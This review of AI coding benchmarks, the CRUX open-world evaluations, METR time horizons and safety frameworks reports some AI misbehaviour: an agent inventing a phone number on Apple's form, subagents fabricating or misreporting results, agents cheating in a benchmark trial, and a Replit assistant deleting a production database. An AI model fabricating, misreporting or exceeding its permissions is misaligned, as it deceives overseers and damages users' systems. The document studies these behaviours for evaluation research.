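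The researchers also required models to write in a different programming language from the original program, which should hurt a model that copies remembered code. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. This is weak evidence about whether models rely on remembered code, since a model that remembers a program written in C may be able to translate it into Python.

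The tests also don't measure code quality. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had three files and 1,173 lines, while the originals had 15 files and 3,068 lines. Some of the difference comes from missing features, but models also put much of their code into a few long functions. Such a program might be hard to extend, but it would still get full marks on ProgramBench if it behaved correctly.

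Other developers have started to address these problems. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 new tasks with more checks for unfair or duplicate tests, though the tasks also come from public code. Epoch AI's similar benchmark, MirrorCode, keeps three of its 25 programs private and allows up to seven days per attempt.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) combines a growing codebase, as in CodeClash, with checks of the finished product's behaviour. Replit uses it to choose models for its coding agent. Agents build 17 web products, nine of them private, through 241 successive feature requests, and another agent then tries out each product in a browser. The three best models pass up to 98% of the individual checks but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts. With an average of 32 checks per product, a few scattered mistakes would produce about that gap.

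## CRUX: evaluation on open-ended real tasks

ProgramBench and ViBench are closer to real work than SWE-bench, but they still need tasks that software can grade automatically. That rules out much of what people might want from an agent, such as getting a company's reviewers to approve an app. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this restriction can make benchmark scores too high or too low.

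Benchmark scores can be too high because a task that is precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on. AI companies increasingly train models on tasks that look like benchmarks, and Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. A model may therefore get very good at such tasks without improving as much at vaguer ones. Benchmarks also leave out most of the mess of real work, such as unclear requests and unexpected events.

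Benchmark scores can be too low because evaluators with hundreds of tasks can't spend much on each one, and nobody steps in when a CAPTCHA blocks the agent, which then fails even if it could have done everything else. Benchmarks also usually report average performance, while early warning of a new ability depends on the best an agent can do. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't show whether any particular score is too high or too low.

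### One long task instead of hundreds

Kapoor and colleagues want to supplement benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, real tasks and people study closely what it did. The main differences are:

| | Typical agent benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Dozens to thousands | One or a few |
| Length, in human working time | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks |
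| Setting | A sealed test environment | Usually live websites, services and users |
| Grading | A program marks the result | People judge the result and read the logs |
| Human help during the run | None | Allowed for obstacles that aren't part of the test |

An evaluation doesn't have to meet every criterion. One of the ten examples in the paper's survey took place in a sealed environment, but it was a single long task that people judged by hand. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The project took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system, and it passed 99% of the deliberately difficult tests made for GCC, a widely used free compiler.

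The compiler had problems that the pass rate doesn't reflect. The code it produced was less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. A user complained that the compiler couldn't handle "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra setup. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed about the project because what it was measuring was never specified. It was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for two weeks, but much less so as a compiler.

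Headlines can also leave out work that people had already done. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet services company, used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, for about $1,100. The agent worked from Next.js's existing tests, and the existing tool Vite supplied much of the functionality. It might have done much worse on a project without such tests and tools.

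Real users can also expose weaknesses that a simulation would miss, because simulated users would try only the tricks that the test's designers had thought of. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money at first and later made a weekly profit, but Wall Street Journal staff who were invited to test the agent talked it into giving away its stock.

### Publishing an iPhone app

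CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, is the group's project for running such evaluations regularly. Its members come from universities, companies, non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store.

The researchers were more interested in Apple's submission requirements than in the app's code. Apple requires screenshots, certificates that identify the developer, a privacy policy at a public web address, and answers to several questionnaires. Its reviewers then decide whether to accept the app.

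The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can run for days and operate a browser. It had almost full control of a virtual Mac, plus accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple. Setting this up took the researchers about eight hours and $50 in model fees. They did two practice runs that stopped short of submission, to avoid wasting Apple's time. They also told the agent that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

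Within 45 minutes, the agent had written an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive windows, such as those for two-factor login, so a person had to handle them. The researchers also had to restart OpenClaw after a crash and approve the app's release.

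They count only the fifth intervention against the agent. The agent couldn't find the login details they had given it for the Apple account, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those details. The agent searched its notes, found an access key in a hidden folder instead, and used the key to resume checking on the app.

The researchers found the agent's other error only when they read the logs. The agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. It could have asked for a real number, as it had asked about the login. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged the fabrication by telling the agent that avoidable requests would count against it.

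An essay version of the paper, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describes these as "just two errors", which slightly understates the app's problems. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting mistakes. Apple still approved the app, so approval is weak evidence of quality.

### $25 of work and ten days of waiting

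The run cost $991 in model fees. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. The researchers had set OpenClaw to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the usual 30, which at first cost $35 an hour, or about $3 per check. Then the agent, unprompted, began keeping shorter notes and delegating the checks to subagents that had less text to read, and the cost fell to $3 an hour. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

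The $25 is a better guide than the $991 to what a spammer might pay per app. The researchers told Apple's product security team about the experiment four weeks before they published it, because agents might soon flood the store with submissions. That was a sensible precaution, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent could do this unaided. A person had to get past Apple's block on automated clicks. The agent also never had to respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

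### Shadowing two research papers

The group planned a new experiment every month or two, and the next one tested whether agents could do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) introduces the "shadow evaluation", in which an agent is given the main question from a good unpublished research paper and that paper's authors grade its answer. Because the paper isn't yet public, the agent can't have seen the findings in training or find them online.

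The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

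For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 in model fees, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors graded the results from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1. Twelve of the project's collaborators had forecast the chance of at least a weak accept beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

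The agents were better at engineering than expected. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 forecasters had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring the personality question but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the alarm, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked for couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

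Both agents could ask a subagent to review their drafts, and it never recommended accepting them. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers look better. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

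### Other explanations for the rejections

A fault in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions may have contributed to the poor results. The researchers' fix restarted the agent with only a short summary of the error and a pointer to its files. This happened 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered, because the two papers were similarly bad. But that is limited evidence, because there were only two runs and the one with more restarts got the lower grade.

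A better reason to blame the agents' judgement is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model in a different scaffold (OpenAI's Codex), made similar mistakes when the researchers repeated the alarm task with it. It used a real dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

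The graders weren't neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, commented in an aside that it "basically misses the point of our paper", which is an unfair standard for an open question. But most of the criticisms don't depend on the graders' preferences. An outsider could see that the agent had picked its five personality traits by hand, or that six failed attempts don't prove something impossible.

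The experiment also had no human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, so the grades don't show how the agents compare with a researcher who has six days.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) is a larger test of a similar ability. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that none of the 135 submissions passed all three stages of grading, and only 21 passed the first, which checks, for example, whether the numbers in the paper match the recorded results. This supports CRUX's finding, although a language model did the grading and a single failed criterion was enough to fail a stage. To check the automatic grading, *Into the Unknown* also had the original papers' authors judge some submissions without knowing which agent had written them.

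### What one or two runs can establish

CRUX's first experiment showed that an agent could publish an app with a little help, but not how often it would succeed. An agent that succeeds in only one of five attempts on average could still pass a single test, and its result would then look the same as that of an agent that succeeds every time.

Failures are also ambiguous, since an agent with a 30% chance of getting each research paper accepted, the median forecaster's estimate, would still fail on both 49% of the time. The very low grades and repeated mistakes are more informative than the two failures. Even so, the title of the group's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is too sweeping for two papers, although the text calls the findings tentative. The result is also specific to the models of mid-2026. The group plans to test more papers with newer models, including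 Claude Opus 5.

Kapoor and colleagues give six recommendations for open-world evaluations:

- State what ability the test measures and what a success would mean.
- Record when, why and how people helped.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Monitor the agent during the run.
- Do practice runs first.
- Report the cost.

These rules would have prevented some of the confusion over the C compiler, and they make it much easier to tell what part of a result is the agent's own work. Published logs also let outsiders check what happened in a run. But nobody can repeat the run exactly, because next time Apple's reviewers may decide differently and the web may contain accounts of the first attempt.

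The rules are less useful for measuring how often an agent succeeds. The paper suggests reporting success rates for a given budget where possible, but CRUX reported only one full run of the app task. Repeating the full run would have burdened Apple, but the researchers could have repeated everything up to the submission. Twenty repeats at roughly $25 each would have cost about $500, half of what they spent on the full run.

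The rules don't restrict which tasks evaluators choose or require them to publish disappointing runs. A company can therefore pick a project that makes its model look good, and a sceptic can pick one that agents are likely to fail. Some of CRUX's leaders have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely, and they acknowledge that this view could affect how they design and interpret their tests. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new non-profit, STABL. One of its founding principles is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's abilities will.

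The group's best answer to this problem is its plan to add people who disagree with it to the core team. Collecting forecasts before the research experiment was a useful start, since collaborators' estimates of the chance of success ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Letting someone who expects agents to succeed choose some of the tasks would help more.

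## How coding scores are used in arguments about AI autonomy

The researchers behind CRUX disagree with many others in AI about what rising scores mean for the future. Much of the disagreement concerns one argument, which runs from better scores to AI systems that work without supervision, and then to the dangers of such systems. People rarely spell it out in full. It has four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

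| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Scores rise because models are becoming more able | Audits of the tests, checks for memorised answers, runs with equal budgets and scaffolds |
| Models that do well on tests also do well at real work | Trials on real projects, judged by people who would use the result |
| Models that are good at tasks can operate without supervision | Reliability over repeated runs, recognition of their own mistakes, records of how often people stepped in |
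| Unsupervised operation brings particular risks, such as AI speeding up AI research | Measurements of research speed, and facts about what the systems have access to |

The audits of SWE-bench give reason to doubt small gains near the top of the scale, but little reason to doubt that models have become much better at fixing bugs. Coding scores are weaker evidence that models can work autonomously, because a model could fix every bug in a benchmark and still need someone to decide which bugs matter.

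### Coding scores in safety frameworks

OpenAI had autonomy in mind when it organised the review that produced SWE-bench Verified. It uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further and release. In 2024 OpenAI used the framework to rate models from Low to Critical in several risk categories, including Model Autonomy. It described the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key component of the Medium level. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, but not one still rated High after safeguards. A SWE-bench score could therefore help place a model at Medium, but OpenAI needed other evidence to decide whether the model's rating was too high for release.

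OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the Medium level and said the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what that level meant. The company also noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. Because a better scaffold might push a model past a threshold after its release, the framework called for repeated tests before, during and after training.

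Coding scores still inform decisions about whether AI systems are safe to use. In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. CAIS tracks SWE-bench Pro on its public dashboard partly to "ground AI safety discussions".

Developers have mostly defined their thresholds for AI research in terms of jobs or speed. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework replaced the Model Autonomy category with one for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in that category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's had one for models that could make AI progress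 substantially faster than its historical rate.

No resolve rate corresponds to an autonomy threshold such as the ability to replace a junior researcher. A low coding score is decent evidence that a model is still far from that threshold, because a model that can hardly fix a bug probably can't do a junior researcher's job. A high score is much less informative, because research also involves choosing questions and judging results. The best models no longer do badly on coding benchmarks, so the benchmarks are now less useful to safety teams.

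### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring models by their 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. This is easier to interpret than a resolve rate because most people have some idea of what an engineer can do in two hours.

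METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

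Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task and checks the logs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

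A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run alone. The name invites that misreading, which METR tries to correct. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. CRUX's app-building agent spent most of its ten days waiting for Apple, and METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

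METR's two-hour figure is also based on human testers who, like the agents, are seeing the problem for the first time. An employee who knows the project may need much less time for the same work.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR also reads the curve at 80% success, and the result is far shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to work out the whole curve, with β at about 0.8:

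| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50% time horizon is the easiest for a forecaster to estimate, but the 99% horizon matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent alone. GPT-5's horizon falls from over two hours at a 50% success rate to half a minute at 99%, though the second figure is extrapolated from the curve and has not been measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

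A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR finds that 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If that is right, models will eventually become highly reliable at tasks they now complete only half the time. At one doubling every four months, GPT-5's successors would need about ten months to reach 80% reliability on tasks of the length GPT-5 completed at 50%, and nearly three years to reach 99%. The Princeton reliability researchers doubt that progress will be so smooth. The existing data can't settle this, because METR can't measure horizons at the high levels of reliability in dispute.

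### A different doubling time on SWE-bench

In the original paper, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from the developers who had screened its tasks for OpenAI, and found that horizons doubled in under three months.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups got their times. METR mostly timed people who were new to the problem. OpenAI's reviewers had time to get to know the code, and estimated how long a fix would take someone who could work it out. For an easy bug, getting to know the code may be most of the job. If the estimates are too low mainly for easy bugs, weak early models get horizons that are too short, and later growth looks faster than it was.

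SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of strong models because few of its tasks would take a person more than an hour. It can't distinguish a model with a four-hour time horizon from one with a forty-hour time horizon.

### The figures for 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends a good deal on the version and the starting date:

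| Period | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Version 1.1 uses the original estimates for models from before 2023, so the match in the top row is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Horizons for individual models changed more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to chance.

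The new set also had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. This soon made long horizons hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning on its website that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

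METR released results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth per year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate. In January, Cotra had guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year and thought 40 hours fairly unlikely.

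The update also tested judgement, on which models did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies to work whose results a program can check.

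Outside analysts mostly trust the rate of growth more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate might still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

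*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them half an hour. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's figures, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a year later, had one of about an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from models passing through this easier range, but that can't explain the growth from one hour to a working week.

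### Forecasts built on the trend

People now routinely cite METR's graph in arguments about AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The most detailed use of it comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

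Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called METR's time horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. Their forecasting model originally used the horizon to date the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now put the horizon's doubling time at 4 months instead of 5.5. He also reduced the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

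Going from a two-hour horizon to roughly a working year takes ten doublings, which is 55 months if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months and 40 months if it doubles every four. Cutting the requirement to a third removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate, so the doubling time matters more.

By August, the same forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the earlier method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

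In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved further from coding tests in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mainly because of this, Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They call for a pause. Research speed is much more direct evidence of AI accelerating AI research than any bug-fixing score, but METR's figure is a rough estimate for one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

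These forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that *AI 2027* predicted SWE-bench scores of 85% by August 2025, when the actual figure was about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Yet in August 2026 their model assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later.

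### A warning that doesn't need exact numbers

The case for taking the trend seriously doesn't depend on the exact horizons. Cotra says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but she still concluded that her forecasts had been too cautious. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, a forecast based on them shifts by 1.2 doublings, or four to five months at the current rate. A shift of that size is unlikely to change someone's decision about whether to prepare for automated AI research.

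This defence covers measurement errors but not abilities that the tests leave out. If research depends on judgement that METR's older tasks never required, longer horizons on those tasks won't show when models acquire it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) both report that models do much worse on companies' actual work than such charts suggest.

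### Ability, adoption and power

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it, how quickly organisations adopt it, and how much power people give it. In their view, a benchmark measures what a model can do, while the risks depend heavily on the other three factors.

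Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and said they took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They object that most tests for such automation use tasks with easily checked answers, on which models do far better than on open-ended work. METR's November results fit that description, and Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests, so the two camps now disagree less about what models can do than about what will follow.

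In medicine, one of their examples, clinical trials would still take years even if AI found promising drugs much faster, so the benefits depend on reforming how regulators test drugs. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, because a company that builds coding agents can use them the same day, without asking a regulator or persuading a cautious customer. The company may still run short of computing power for experiments, but slow adoption is a poor reason to expect delay there. Coding agents have also spread quickly outside the AI companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early 2026.

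Lifland and colleagues want to stop or slow the most advanced AI development before companies automate their research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capable models to be widely available whatever happens, so they put more weight on making society resilient to misuse and accidents.

Their distinction between ability and power is useful even to someone who rejects their forecast. A model's capability for autonomy is what it could do if left alone, while the autonomy it has been granted depends on whether it is allowed to merge code, spend money or delete data, and whether anyone checks first. An agent with a week-long horizon has little autonomy if a person approves each command. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database in 2025 was far less capable than today's models, but it had enough access to do serious damage. Anyone assessing that kind of risk would learn more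 from a list of the agent's permissions than from its SWE-bench score.

People check a coding agent less as it makes fewer mistakes, so better scores lead to wider permissions even if nobody deliberately grants them. Agents also don't always stay within their limits, as the cheating in ProgramBench's internet trial showed, so a written rule alone doesn't determine how much freedom an agent has.

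## Do coding scores carry over to real software work?

Giving coding agents more freedom as their scores rise makes sense only if they do about as well at real work as they do on tests. A benchmark can overstate how good agents are at real work now and still show how quickly they are improving. For example, an agent that solves 80% of a benchmark but only 40% of similar real jobs is much less useful than its score suggests, but if both figures have doubled in a year, the benchmark gives a fair idea of the speed of progress.

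Even when the tests are fair and the answers haven't leaked, a patch can pass and still be one that nobody would want to use.

### Would the project accept the patch?

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests.

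The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing who had written them, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so a good patch can fail a review for reasons of taste. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

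Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the bug or broke other code. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much worse.

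The comparison with people isn't quite fair to the agents, which had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a rejected change. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Some maintainers may also have recognised the old gold patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse. On the other hand, METR deleted the agents' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to ask for tests, though real projects often do.

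Most of the rejected patches needed more than a quick correction. Even when METR counted every patch the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

METR also calculated the models' 50% time horizons, using first the tests and then the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
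|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The gap between the columns is large for every model after the first. The trend in the second column is much less certain, because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks. In the main results, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench overstated how useful these models' patches were, but weak evidence that it overstated how fast they were improving.

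It also can't show how much supervision would have closed the gap, because no agent got to respond to a review.

### Code that has to last

A maintainer might reject working code because it will be hard to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents run into this problem when they repeatedly extend their own programs.

The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a code search tool that at first only has to handle Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the program at the start will have a lot to rewrite. The agent begins each stage with its earlier code but no record of its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

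None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. This score is strict because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can count against the agent repeatedly. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only each stage's new tests were counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of the main features were counted.

The researchers also measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function f gets a weight

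$$m(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 200 out of 400, or 0.5.

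Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects. It rose during 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human projects' histories. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose, meaning more of its lines were duplicated or needless.

The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers wrote many of its rules to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. The human projects also weren't attempts at the same problems. Orlanski and colleagues say agents' code erodes five times as fast as people's, but they compare agent stages that each add a major feature with human changes of any size, sampled from a project's history.

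When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. Its code still got worse from stage to stage, and the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code therefore didn't help the agent within these short projects. Untidy code had also done little visible harm in CodeClash.

Progress differed between companies. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and the strict score rose from 9.7% to 14.8%. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, erosion rose slightly and the strict score fell by one percentage point. All these models predate the current generation.

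Nobody reviewed the code between stages, so the benchmark measures what happens without supervision. A reviewer who rejected a 240-line function might have prevented much of the decline.

### Developers with and without AI

Code that needs repair can still save time if repairing it is quicker than writing it. METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

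In METR's trial, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The developers believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains. The trial's result is specific to people working on code they knew well, where an assistant has less to offer.

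In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in completion time with AI:

| Group | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
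| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

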